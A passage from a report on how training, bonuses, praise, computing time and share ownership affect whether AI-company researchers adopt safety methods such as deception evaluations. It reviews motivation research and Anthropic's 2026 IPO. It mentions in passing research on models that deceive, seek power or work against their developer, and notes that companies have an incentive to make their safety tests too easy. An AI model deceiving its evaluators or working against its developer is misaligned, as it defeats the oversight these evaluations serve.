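Follow-up is often short as well, as it was for the safety inspectors. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management* describes a study by Devos and colleagues (2007) in which motivation to transfer explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in transfer, equivalent to a correlation of 0.43. However, the study measured transfer only one to three months after the training. Axtell and colleagues (1997) found that motivation to transfer predicted use both one month and one year later. That is encouraging, although the trainees rated themselves. At an AI developer, a year could cover several model releases, and the method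 taught may have changed by then.

### What poor measurement hides

Poor measurement can hide real effects as well as create false ones. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and psychologists estimate by how much with a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If a motivation questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a rating of transfer has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 69 per cent of the true one. An observed 0.23 would then mean a true correlation of about 0.33, and the average trainee would move to the 57th percentile. A single yes-or-no question, like the one Gegenfurtner asked the inspectors' supervisors, probably lowers the observed correlation even further.

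Most studies may also define transfer too narrowly, as Baldwin and colleagues argue. They cite Ellington, Surface, Blume and Wilson (2015), who found that a longer gap after training went with lower scores on a standardised skill test, but not with lower supervisors' ratings of how well people generalised the skill. Surveys could similarly underestimate the transfer of safety methods. A researcher who invents a better deception test because of what she learned on a course might report that she never uses the one she was taught.

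These are good reasons not to dismiss a small correlation, but the formula cannot correct the same-source problem. People who tend to answer favourably do so fairly consistently across questions, so the formula treats this tendency as real variation and enlarges it too. Nobody knows whether the hidden effects or the false ones are larger in safety work. It would be prudent to plan for a shift of a few percentile points, though the shift could be larger.

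### Open and closed skills

An average across all kinds of training may not fit either running scripted evaluations or designing new ones. According to QIC-WD, the relationships that Blume and colleagues found to be stronger for open skills include those for motivation and confidence. A plausible explanation is that someone following a script has little to decide beyond whether to follow it, while someone designing a deception evaluation decides which situations to try, how long to spend on a strange transcript, and whether to look again after finding nothing the first time. Extra motivation could improve each of these decisions.

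If so, the 55th-percentile forecast is probably too low for open safety work and too high for scripted evaluations. This is another reason to reward the open work and rely on required reviews for routine evaluations.

The evidence for the difference has a weakness, though. Open skills are harder for an outsider to observe, so studies of them may rely more on trainees' own impressions. If they do, same-source bias would inflate the correlations for open skills more than those for closed skills.

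Raising confidence is less certain to help than raising motivation. In a meta-analysis of performance in general, Judge and colleagues (2007) found that confidence lost most of its predictive power once they accounted for other differences between individuals. This suggests that confidence is partly a sign of ability, and that teaching people would help more than praising them until they feel ready.

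### Voluntary and compulsory courses

Some AI developers will want to make safety courses compulsory, and it seems natural to worry that compulsion spoils motivation. The 2016 meta-analysis by Gegenfurtner and colleagues covered 29 studies with 4,729 trainees, who attended voluntarily in 20 of the studies and had to attend in the other nine. It measured goal orientations, which are general tendencies in why people take on tasks, and not motivation to transfer. The corrected correlations with transfer were:

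| Trainee's goal | Voluntary courses | Compulsory courses |
|---|---|---|
| To develop competence | 0.40 (17 studies) | 0.18 (9 studies) |
| To show competence to others | 0.01 (17 studies) | 0.06 (7 studies) |
| To avoid looking incompetent | −0.07 (8 studies) | −0.45 (2 studies) |

The first row's support for voluntary attendance is suggestive, but much weaker than it looks. The uncorrected correlations were 0.21 and 0.12, so the corrections more than doubled the gap. Gegenfurtner and colleagues report a significance test that treats the averages as far more precise than the variation between studies allows. A rough calculation from that variation puts the gap at two or three times its margin of random error. The −0.45 in the last row comes from only 342 people.

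The table shows that the wish to develop competence better predicts who transfers when people choose to attend, not that volunteers transfer more. A compulsory course could raise everyone's use of a method and still produce a lower correlation, if people with little interest in the subject used it too. Gegenfurtner and colleagues recommend voluntary attendance where it is practical, which goes further than their results support.

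Studies comparing voluntary and mandatory training have had mixed results. Hicks and Klimoski (1987) found that trainees who felt free to decide whether to attend scored higher afterwards. Tsai and Tai (2003) found that people who had to attend were more motivated, apparently because they took the requirement as a sign that the training was important. Dysvik and Kuvaas (2008) found no relationship between having a choice and performance.

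Van Dongen and colleagues (2008) gave trainees voluntary access to a simulator for endoscopic surgery, but few used it, largely because they had no time during working hours. Adding a competition and publicly announcing individual results increased training time only marginally. At an AI developer, the engineers with the tightest release schedules would probably be the first to skip a voluntary course, and they may need it most.

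A compulsory course can still leave people some choice. Gegenfurtner and colleagues suggest letting trainees decide which programme to take or when to take it. An employer that offers a choice then has to honour it. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management* summarises an experiment by Baldwin, Magjuka and Loher (1991), which found that trainees who stated a preference and then had to take a different course were less motivated, and learned less, than trainees who had no choice.

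### Whether an employer can raise motivation

Motivation seems to change over time. In *Predicting transfer of training through the unified model of task-specific motivation*, Jansen in de Wal, de Jong and colleagues (2023) followed trainees over a period and found that changes in personal and workplace factors predicted changes in their motivation to transfer what they had learned to their work. This evidence is observational, but it suggests that employers may be able to change the motivation people bring to a course.

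Two more recent meta-analyses link motivation mainly to the workplace. QIC-WD concludes, citing Hughes and colleagues (2020), that support from supervisors, peers and the organisation, along with coaching and feedback, improves transfer by raising the motivation to transfer. Chung, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Is it time to update and expand training motivation theory?*, revisited Colquitt and colleagues' theory using research from this century. Lead Read Today, a management publication from Ohio State University, uses their results to advise managers to build commitment and involvement by supporting employees and expressing appreciation. However, that advice concerns motivation to learn, which had almost no relationship with use of the training in Chiaburu and Lindsay's survey.

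According to Baldwin and colleagues, the interventions meant to improve transfer in the 2010 meta-analysis had small effects, whether they came before or after training. Most studies tested one intervention at a time, and Baldwin and colleagues think that combining several, including changes to the workplace, might do better. Until someone shows that, a rise of half a standard deviation from a single award or bonus looks optimistic. With a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation, the average researcher would reach only the 52nd percentile, and about 32 in 100 researchers would test for deception, up from 30.

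## Judging whether a reward will strengthen or weaken motivation

Some rewards raise motivation a good deal and others lower it. Researchers have rarely studied rewards for using what people learned on a course, so most of the evidence concerns rewards for ordinary work or for solving puzzles in a laboratory. None of the studies below took place at an AI developer.

### Rewards for using what a course taught

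The closest evidence comes from behaviour modelling training, in which trainers describe a set of behaviours, show people performing them, and give trainees practice and feedback. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Behavior Modeling Training* (Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan, 2005) pooled 117 studies. According to ScienceForWork's *Training*, a summary for managers, these covered more than 4,200 participants, mostly in workplaces. The training had a large effect on knowledge and skills but only a modest one on behaviour at work. Trainees applied the new skills more at work where employers rewarded people for using them or penalised them for not doing so. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* gives performance appraisal as an example of such a consequence.

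This supports rewarding the use of safety methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Taylor and colleagues compared separate studies, and an employer who attaches consequences to a skill probably supports it in other ways too. Transfer was also better where trainees set themselves goals and where their supervisors had taken the course. The analysis grouped rewards with sanctions, so either could account for the result. An appraisal is also not much like a bonus, because it usually includes comments on how well the person did the work.

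For *Influence of General Perceptions of the Training Environment on Pretraining Motivation*, Facteau and colleagues (1995) surveyed 967 managers and supervisors. Intrinsic incentives, such as a chance to develop, and compliance incentives, meaning that the employer expects people to attend, both predicted motivation before training. Pay and promotion are not among the reported predictors. Motivation before training, along with support from supervisors, peers and subordinates, predicted how much of their training participants thought they had applied on the job. All the data came from one questionnaire, so same-source bias could explain part of the pattern.

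*Assessing the antecedents of transfer intentions in a training context* (Machin and Fogarty, 2004) partly dealt with that problem by adjusting for how positive or negative people's moods generally are. After the adjustment, positive reinforcement was the only aspect of the transfer climate still related to motivation before training, but it did not predict whether trainees planned to use the training afterwards.

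These results are only loosely consistent. They make it likely that consequences at work matter, but they are poor evidence that a bonus or a promotion would have any effect beyond that of an appraisal and a supportive manager.

### What incentives achieve while they last

There is more research on incentives for work in general, and it includes many experiments. Condly, Clark and Stolovitch (2003), in *The Effects of Incentives on Workplace Performance*, started with about 600 studies and kept the 45 that had a baseline or comparison group and reported enough statistics. Across the 64 comparisons in these studies, incentives raised performance by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, which Condly and colleagues present as a gain of 22 per cent.

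That percentage is misleading because it doesn't measure output. They obtained it by multiplying the standardised difference by 34 per cent, the share of people who fall between the average and one standard deviation above it on a bell-shaped curve. A difference of 0.65 means that the average person with an incentive would outperform about 74 per cent of people without one. Whether that amounts to one extra evaluation a year or ten depends on how much people's output varied in the first place.

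The average also hides a lot of variation:

| Type of incentive or task | Gain (d) | Average person's new percentile | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking up new work | 0.43 | 67th | 7 |
| Persisting with familiar work | 0.79 | 79th | 42 |
| Putting in more mental effort | 0.76 | 78th | 15 |
| Cash | 0.79 | 79th | 52 |
| Gifts, meals or travel | 0.38 | 65th | 12 |
| Rewards for individuals | 0.55 | 71st | 55 |
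| Rewards for whole teams | 1.40 | 92nd | 9 |

The first row is the most relevant to an engineer who has never tested a model for deception, and it is among the weakest. Its gain of 0.43 is still large compared with the forecasts based on motivation and transfer. If 30 in every 100 researchers now test before a release, that gain would raise the number to about 46, whereas the forecast for half a standard deviation of extra motivation was only 34.

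The gap probably arises because these experiments rewarded people for exactly the behaviour that the researchers then counted, and some of the behaviours were small, such as returning a survey or giving blood. Setting aside two days before a release is a much bigger request. Condly and colleagues also warn that only the most carefully planned incentive programmes are rigorously evaluated, and a research foundation set up by the incentive-travel industry partly funded their work. So 46 is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

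Two gaps in this research matter for an AI developer. None of the 45 studies tested praise or recognition, although Condly and colleagues had planned to include them. The studies also measured performance only while the incentive was on offer. Condly and colleagues ask for research on whether performance drops when a programme ends, which psychologists studying crowding out had already debated for three decades.

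### What happens when the reward stops

In the classic experiment, Deci paid some college students to work on an interesting puzzle and gave others the same puzzle without pay. He then left them all free to do as they liked, and the paid students spent less time on the puzzle than the unpaid ones. Researchers call this measure "free-choice" activity and treat it as a sign of interest because nobody is being rewarded for the work at that point.

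*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments. A reward's effect on intrinsic motivation depended on what people had to do to earn it. The table's second column gives invented equivalents from safety work.

| What earned the reward | Possible equivalent | Free-choice activity (d) | Average person's new percentile | Self-reported interest (d) |
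|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | A payment for joining a week of testing | −0.40 | 34th | −0.15 |
| Completing the task | A bonus for each finished evaluation | −0.36 | 36th | −0.17 |
| Doing the task well | A bonus for evaluations that pass expert review | −0.28 | 39th | No clear change |
| Doing the task, with praise as the only reward | An expert's comment that a test was well designed | +0.33 | 63rd | +0.31 |

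Surprise rewards made practically no difference, presumably because nobody could have been working for them. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students, and praise tended to do children less good, which is mildly reassuring for employers. A less reassuring result comes from a small group of experiments in which people could earn a reward for doing well but some received less than the full amount, as most people do under most corporate bonus schemes. Free-choice activity in those experiments fell by 0.88 standard deviations, which would put the average person at the 19th percentile.

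Judy Cameron and David Pierce disputed the idea that rewards undermine intrinsic motivation. Their 1994 meta-analysis of 96 experiments found no reduction overall, and praise increased it. They found harm, which they considered slight, only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task. Deci and colleagues objected that the meta-analysis had averaged results from interesting tasks with results from dull ones, in which people have little interest to lose. They said it had also combined types of reward that have opposite effects.

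In a new analysis in 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce found that rewards increased free-choice activity on tasks that people had found boring. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards reduced it if people expected them and did not have to reach any particular standard. The researchers found no such reduction when the reward depended on how well people did.

Both camps accept that praise tends to help and that paying people merely to do something interesting makes them do less of it unpaid. They disagree about the effect of rewards for reaching a standard, which is the kind an AI developer would most want to use, and about whether any of these effects matter outside a laboratory.

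Fang, Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, sum up the sceptical view among pay specialists as "more smoke than fire". Gagné and Deci (2005), in *Self-determination theory and work motivation*, had defended the original findings that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation as robust, at least for expected, tangible rewards given for doing or completing a task. They added that contingent rewards, competition and evaluation can all harm creativity. Condly and colleagues found that programmes in which only the top performers won a prize worked about as well as programmes open to everyone, but this finding covers performance during the programme, not the losers' motivation afterwards.

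The sceptics have a good point that the experiments are unrealistic. A typical one lasts about an hour, uses an unimportant puzzle, and then removes the reward permanently, whereas employees keep receiving a salary and rarely lose a promotion. But free-choice activity has a counterpart at an AI developer. An employee who has finished an evaluation with a clean result, and has already secured the credit, can choose whether to read another fifty transcripts because one answer looked odd. No scheme can reward every decision of that kind, and a scheme that made people less inclined to look again could do more harm than good.

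It is also unclear whether findings about puzzles, which mostly concern enjoyment, apply to safety specialists who work from conviction. There is some evidence that money can interfere with a sense of duty too. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked Swiss citizens whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, and support fell by half when the offer included compensation. The survey covered a single, unusual decision, so it shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

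### Quantity and quality

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 studies from four decades. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people were also working for an incentive, with corrected correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. When both were analyzed together, incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of their work.

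They also found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when the incentive depended directly on performance. They describe this as crowding out, but another explanation also fits. If a bonus persuades uninterested people to work as hard as interested ones, interest will explain less of the difference in their performance, even though nobody has become less interested.

Other evidence conflicts on how much financial incentives improve quality. Condly and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis, by Jenkins and colleagues (1998), found corrected correlations with incentives of 0.34 for quantity and only 0.08 for quality. Condly and colleagues convert these to gains of 12 and 3 per cent, but that treats correlations as standardised differences. With groups of equal size, the correlations correspond to differences of about 0.7 and 0.16, so the effect on quantity was roughly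 as large as in their own data. But in those data, incentives improved quality (0.76, from 15 comparisons) at least as much as quantity (0.63, from 48).

These results may fit together if incentives improve quality when someone can measure it and rewards it directly. A typist can earn a bonus for making fewer errors because errors are easy to count. The quality of a deception evaluation is much harder to judge, so a scheme is likely to reward the number of evaluations instead and draw effort away from doing them well, which economists call the multitask problem. This explanation is an inference, but it suggests that a developer unwilling to pay for expert judgement should not attach rewards to the work whose quality matters most.

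### What people infer from a reward

Neither side of the dispute explains very well why the same bonus might help in one company and do harm in another. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, offer an economic explanation that doesn't assume people dislike rewards. In their model, an employer knows something the worker doesn't, such as how tedious a task is or how likely the worker is to succeed at it, and uses that knowledge to choose a reward. The worker infers why the employer offered it, combines that inference with whatever she has heard or experienced herself, and decides how hard to try.

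The effect of a reward on effort then has two parts:

effect on effort = direct incentive + (effect of the reward on her beliefs × effect of her beliefs on effort)

The direct incentive is positive. The other part can be positive or negative, depending on what she infers.

Suppose an AI developer wants a researcher to take up a new kind of evaluation. The work is either interesting, with a burden to her of 2 units, or tedious, with a burden of 6. The developer knows which from other teams, but she thinks the two are equally likely, so she expects a burden of 4. She values doing the work at 5 for her own reasons, so she expects a net benefit of 1 and would do it unprompted.

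Now the developer offers a bonus worth 1. She believes the company offers such bonuses for 80 per cent of tedious tasks and 20 per cent of interesting ones. The offer therefore raises her estimate that the work is tedious from 50 to 80 per cent, and her expected cost rises to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Her net benefit is now 5 + 1 − 5.2 = 0.8, so she is slightly less keen than before, even though the company is paying for a bonus. If it withdraws the bonus before she has tried the work, her net benefit falls to −0.2 and she won't do the work.

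These invented figures reproduce the main result of Bénabou and Tirole's model, that a reward may motivate people weakly while it lasts and reduce their motivation after it ends. Bénabou and Tirole see a similar pattern in programmes that reward people for losing weight, giving up smoking or wearing seat belts. According to a survey by Alfie Kohn, an outspoken critic of rewards, participants who received rewards complied better at first and worse in the long run.

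The example also shows why the size of a reward matters. A bonus of more than 1.2 would outweigh the bad news and make her keener than she was at the start. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found something similar when they gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received only a flat fee answered about 28 correctly. Those who were also paid a tiny amount for each correct answer averaged 23, and those paid ten times that amount averaged about 35.

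In this model, a reward crowds out motivation only if the employer knows something relevant that the worker does not and is more inclined to offer a reward when the news is bad. If the company in the example reserved its bonuses for work it had found worthwhile and absorbing, the same offer would lower the worker's expected cost to 2.8 and raise her net benefit to 3.2. Bénabou and Tirole call this crowding in. They make a similar argument about delegation. If an employer gives more freedom to people it thinks highly of, a worker who receives more freedom learns that her employer thinks well of her.

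The first condition, that the employer knows more about the work than the employee does, probably holds for some groups at an AI developer and not for others. An evaluation specialist knows far better than the finance department whether her work is tedious, so she can't learn much about it from a bonus, though she could still take the bonus as a sign that the company doubts she would do the work without one. A reinforcement learning engineer who has never run a deception evaluation could infer more from a bonus for running one. Bénabou and Tirole expect the employer's advantage in knowledge to be greater in new occupations than in standardised jobs, and most safety methods are new.

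A later article, *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), considers what other people infer about a person's motives. Suppose 20 researchers in a group of 100 run extra safety tests without any reward, and everyone assumes they do it because they care. A bonus then attracts another 20 who want the money. A colleague who sees someone running an extra test can now be only about 50 per cent sure that she cares about safety. The original 20 have lost part of their reputation for caring, and any who valued that part more than the bonus may run fewer tests.

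Publicity makes this worse, because more people see that she was paid. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, asked students to perform a simple task that earned donations for a charity. Paying the students too increased their effort when they worked in private, but made little difference when others would learn what they had done. Unpaid students worked harder in public than in private, which fits the theory, since nobody could suspect them of doing it for pay.

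### Recent experiments in workplaces

Two recent field experiments suggest that these inferences can matter in real jobs, and that bonuses sometimes have no effect for more ordinary reasons. In *When Bonuses Backfire*, Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2024) offered apprentices at a retail chain a bonus for good attendance. Absence among those offered money rose by nearly half. Most likely, the apprentices had taken regular attendance for granted, and the bonus led them to see it as something extra. Newer apprentices, with less time to learn what the company expected, seem to have accounted for most of the rise.

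A bonus for testing a model before its release resembles a reward for attendance. An engineer who had assumed that everyone tests might conclude from the bonus that testing is optional. The comparison is imperfect, because attendance is a simple duty and evaluation is skilled work, but it is a reason not to attach a bonus to anything a developer wants people to regard as a minimum.

In Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang's *Performance Pay and Prior Learning* (2021), district and store managers at a retail chain could earn bonuses based on sales. On average, the bonuses had a negligible effect. Sales rose only in stores whose managers had little experience, apparently because experienced managers had already found most of the ways to sell more. That would explain the negligible average effect without crowding out. Bonuses could likewise have little effect on safety specialists, who may already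 be doing nearly everything they know how to do.

### A rule for judging a reward

Judging a reward's likely effect on motivation starts with how people regard the work now. If they find it dull and rarely do it, a reward puts little existing motivation at risk, and the evidence that incentives raise performance is fairly strong. If they find it absorbing or do it from conviction, they have more motivation to lose, and four features of the reward deserve a closer look.

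| Feature | Harm is less likely if | Harm is more likely if | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency | The reward depends on a clear standard of quality, or comes as a surprise | People earn it just for taking part or finishing, or most receive only part of it | Strong in laboratories for taking part and finishing; disputed for standards; thin in workplaces |
| Tone | It comes with specific information about what the person did well | It comes with pressure to do as the employer wishes | A few experiments, which agree with the theory |
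| Size | It is large enough to be worth having | It is a token sum | One striking experiment and a model |
| Publicity | The recognition is public but no money comes with it, or the money is private | The company publicises a cash payment for doing the right thing | A model and a small number of experiments |

The evidence on tone comes mainly from experiments that varied the wording of praise. In the few that Deci, Koestner and Ryan could compare, praise that informed people raised free-choice activity by 0.66 standard deviations, while praise that pressured them, such as saying they had done as they "should", lowered it by 0.44. A manager who writes "your second scenario caught a lie that our standard test misses" is therefore less likely to weaken motivation than one who writes "good, keep your numbers up".

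Size is the least reliable guide of the four. A large bonus may avoid the insult of a token one, but it also gives people more reason to chase whatever measure it is based on.

The rule can support a bonus for one part of an evaluation but not for another. Labelling hundreds of transcripts is dull, and a colleague can check a sample of the labels, so a bonus for accurate labelling carries little risk. Specialists tend to enjoy designing new ways to catch a model lying, but the quality of a design is hard to judge. Paying a fixed sum for each new design would reward people merely for completing an interesting task, which both camps in the dispute warn against. Detailed praise from an expert would be cheaper and probably safer.

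The same offer can also affect two groups differently. Engineers who never run evaluations have little habit or interest to lose, while specialists who already run them without extra pay have much more. To get some idea of how each group would react before committing any money, a developer can describe the proposed reward to a few people in each and ask why they think the company would offer it. If the engineers say that testing must be important, the reward may work as intended. If they say that testing must be optional, or the specialists say that the company doesn't trust them, the developer should change the offer before announcing it.

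## Checking the findings against how AI developers reward staff

Asking staff how they would interpret an offer is worthwhile partly because the evidence on rewards comes from jobs unlike theirs. The apprentices worked in shops, the students solved puzzles, and the safety inspectors attended courses on protective clothing. Two recent reviews cover safety work at AI developers, but one counted published papers and the other scored written policies. Neither measured whether staff use what they learn in safety courses, and the studies used to predict this all took place outside AI developers. Whoever designs the rewards therefore has to work out how each difference between the workplaces changes the predictions, which is less reliable than measuring the result.

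### Very high pay, much of it in shares

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, made it unusually clear in November 2026 what staff at one AI developer own. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filing that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, and 1.1 billion other share awards. Employees could use the options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and the shares sold for $83, so each option was worth about $80 on average. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

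The average is a poor guide to what most of them own. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee had little more than $10 million.

Suppose a developer offers such a person $50,000 for a good deception evaluation. The bonus adds 0.5 per cent to her $10 million in shares. If people value money in proportion to what they already have, as economists often assume for simplicity, it means as much to her as $500 would to someone with $100,000. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the shares had risen to about $105 by the end of November. That rise would have added more than $2.6 million to her stake in eleven days, the equivalent of over fifty such bonuses.

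So the large average effect of cash in Condly and colleagues' analysis is a weaker guide to the effect of modest bonuses at a company like this. A small bonus might even resemble the tiny payments in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment, which lowered students' scores. But people treat money as a sign of rank. If only ten researchers a year receive $50,000, they may value it mainly as recognition, in which case the company could probably get much of the effect for less.

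The shares themselves give staff a reason to care about release dates, which could make them more careful or less. Suppose that delaying a release by two weeks to run an evaluation would cut the company's value by 0.5 per cent, and that a serious accident would cut it by 10 per cent (both figures are invented). The delay would cost the researcher with $10 million in shares $50,000, cancelling her bonus, while the accident would cost her $1 million. Running her evaluation is therefore in her financial interest only if it has more than a one in twenty chance of preventing the accident. This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company that never affects its share price, and preventing such harm is a large part of the purpose of safety methods.

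Anthropic's rules on selling keep most staff wealth invested in the company for a while. Fore explains that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The value of the other 55 per cent still depends on the share price. Selling may also make people more independent, because a researcher who has turned $4.5 million of shares into cash can more easily hold up a release and risk annoying her manager.

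All these figures describe one company at an exceptional moment. A single model release probably affects share value less at Google DeepMind, which belongs to a much larger company.

### Outside offers and influence over the employer

Supervisors affect transfer partly because they control things that employees can't easily get elsewhere, but the best-known AI researchers can get most of those things elsewhere. In June 2026, two of them left Google within a week of each other to join OpenAI and Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). They were Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on the Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold.

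Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for scarce top researchers pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Some researchers also get favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to criticise rivals and discuss the AI race in public. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", and researchers and other staff at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

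It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees in a dispute over sensitive information, so its tolerance of dissent has limits.

Employees at Anthropic also have some formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to issue employees other than the co-founders a special class of shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but have no financial value. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This role in governing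 the company doesn't give an individual researcher two free days before a release.

A supervisor's support probably predicts transfer less well for researchers with strong outside offers, because they can appeal to more senior managers or leave. They may also find promises of reward more believable, since a company that breaks its word risks losing them, and this would raise instrumentality in Vroom's formula. But Curi is describing a small elite. An engineer two years into her career, whose manager writes her appraisal, is in much the same position as employees elsewhere, so the usual findings about supervisors should apply to her.

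Mobility also makes training riskier for the employer, because someone who learns to evaluate models well becomes more attractive to rivals. Society may still benefit if she uses the skill at another developer, but the company that paid for the course won't see the return in its own records.

### Computing resources, projects and credit

Besides money, researchers may want more computing time, a say in what they work on, their names on papers, or credit for a successful model. The evidence that these act as rewards at AI developers is mostly indirect.

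Computing power is scarce enough to be worth having. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. This report earlier described the need for computing time as an obstacle to using a safety method, but access to computing time can also be a reward. It is an unusual reward because it makes the next piece of work easier as well as more attractive.

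Suppose a researcher puts her chance of completing a good evaluation at 0.4 and the chance that the company will reward it at 0.5, and gives the reward a value of 5. Her motivational force is 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.0. A bigger bonus that raises the reward's value to 6 increases the force to 1.2. A guaranteed allocation of computing time that raises her chance of success to 0.7 increases it to 1.75, even if she attaches no prestige to the allocation. The numbers are invented, but the advantage of computing time doesn't depend on her needing the money.

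Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic's policy made one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for overseeing the allocation of enough resources to carry out the policy. An officer with that duty could reserve computing time for good safety work, although the policy does not show how often this happens.

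Letting staff choose their next project should also be safer than paying a bonus, at least in theory, because it supports autonomy and, in Bénabou and Tirole's model, signals the employer's good opinion. But if the most admired projects are all about making models more capable, a company's best evaluator may use the choice to leave safety work. Computing time that she can spend on anything carries the same risk. A developer could avoid this by limiting both to safety work, for example by letting her decide which unexplained behaviour to investigate next.

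Giving staff credit for model launches probably hinders safety methods more often than it helps them. If an evaluation stops a launch, nobody gets that credit, and the people who built the model may resent the evaluation. If promotion committees look mainly at launches, the multitask problem is likely to be worse than in most workplaces that researchers have studied, because launches are so much more visible than the rest of the job.

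Authorship has a different weakness, which is that companies may keep safety research private. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list reasons for this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*: the results might help a competitor build better models or have implications for national security, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. They expect companies to be especially likely to withhold work on making models resist attacks, since publishing it could help attackers.

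Two researchers can therefore do equally useful work and earn very different reputations. A published paper improves a researcher's outside job offers and her standing at work, while an unpublished defence improves only her standing at work, and only if colleagues know about it. Recognition inside the company should matter more for people whose best work has to stay secret.

### Safety work that companies already had reason to reward

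Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. The results are dated, but they show which kinds of safety work had commercial support before anyone designed a special reward for it.

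| Type of safety work | Papers | Commercial reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 | Models become more helpful and offend fewer users |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal workings) | 19 | It impresses potential recruits and could help meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack) | 10 | Customers can use models where mistakes are costly |
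| Safety evaluations | 9 | They help satisfy regulators and support claims that a model is safe |
| Studying whether models seek power | 3 | Weak: some remedies could make models less useful |
| Building deliberately misaligned models to study | 1 | Weak: the work could alarm the public, prompt regulation or increase legal liability |
| Controlling models that may be working against the developer | 0 | Weak, except that it could allow the use of models that nobody fully trusts |

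The first two rows account for 50 of the 80 papers. A researcher who improves human feedback helps improve the product, so the company already has reason to reward her, and a special safety reward would add little. But showing that a model can learn to deceive may create a legal problem for the company, and without a special reward, a researcher who does this work would depend on her own convictions or on managers who share them.

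Evaluation work is awkward to reward because companies benefit both from having evaluations and from passing them. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company has an incentive to make its tests too easy. Rewarding staff for each completed evaluation would add to that incentive. A reward for finding a failure, or for showing that an existing test misses something, would counteract it.

The counts don't measure effort, because each paper went into only one category and unpublished work was left out. Incentives have also changed since 2024. Stelling and colleagues describe a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them, and a European code of practice under which signatories give theirs to regulators. A fine of that size is trivial for a company that has just raised $81 billion, but a public violation might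 hurt it more. The law and the code probably give companies more reason to reward evaluations than they had when the review appeared.

### Mission and money

Delaney and colleagues left employees' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of research, but they noted that all three companies' founders had wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. If many of the staff joined for the same reason, they have more motivation to lose when a reward is badly designed.

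Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source quoted in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Mills reports that the company's interviews include a question about putting its mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, although posts on an anonymous website suggest that candidates heard it in 2025.

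The question is a poor measure of motivation. Candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One person wrote online that the interviewer did not seem to like their admission that they would be unhappy if the shares became worthless. An interviewer could therefore reject an honest candidate who wants both to do good and to be paid, and accept someone who has been coached to give the expected answer.

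Anthropic also does not negotiate over pay, according to Mills. This may make people think less about money once they have joined, and it prevents the best negotiators from earning more than colleagues who do the same work. The policy isn't evidence of why anyone accepted their offer.

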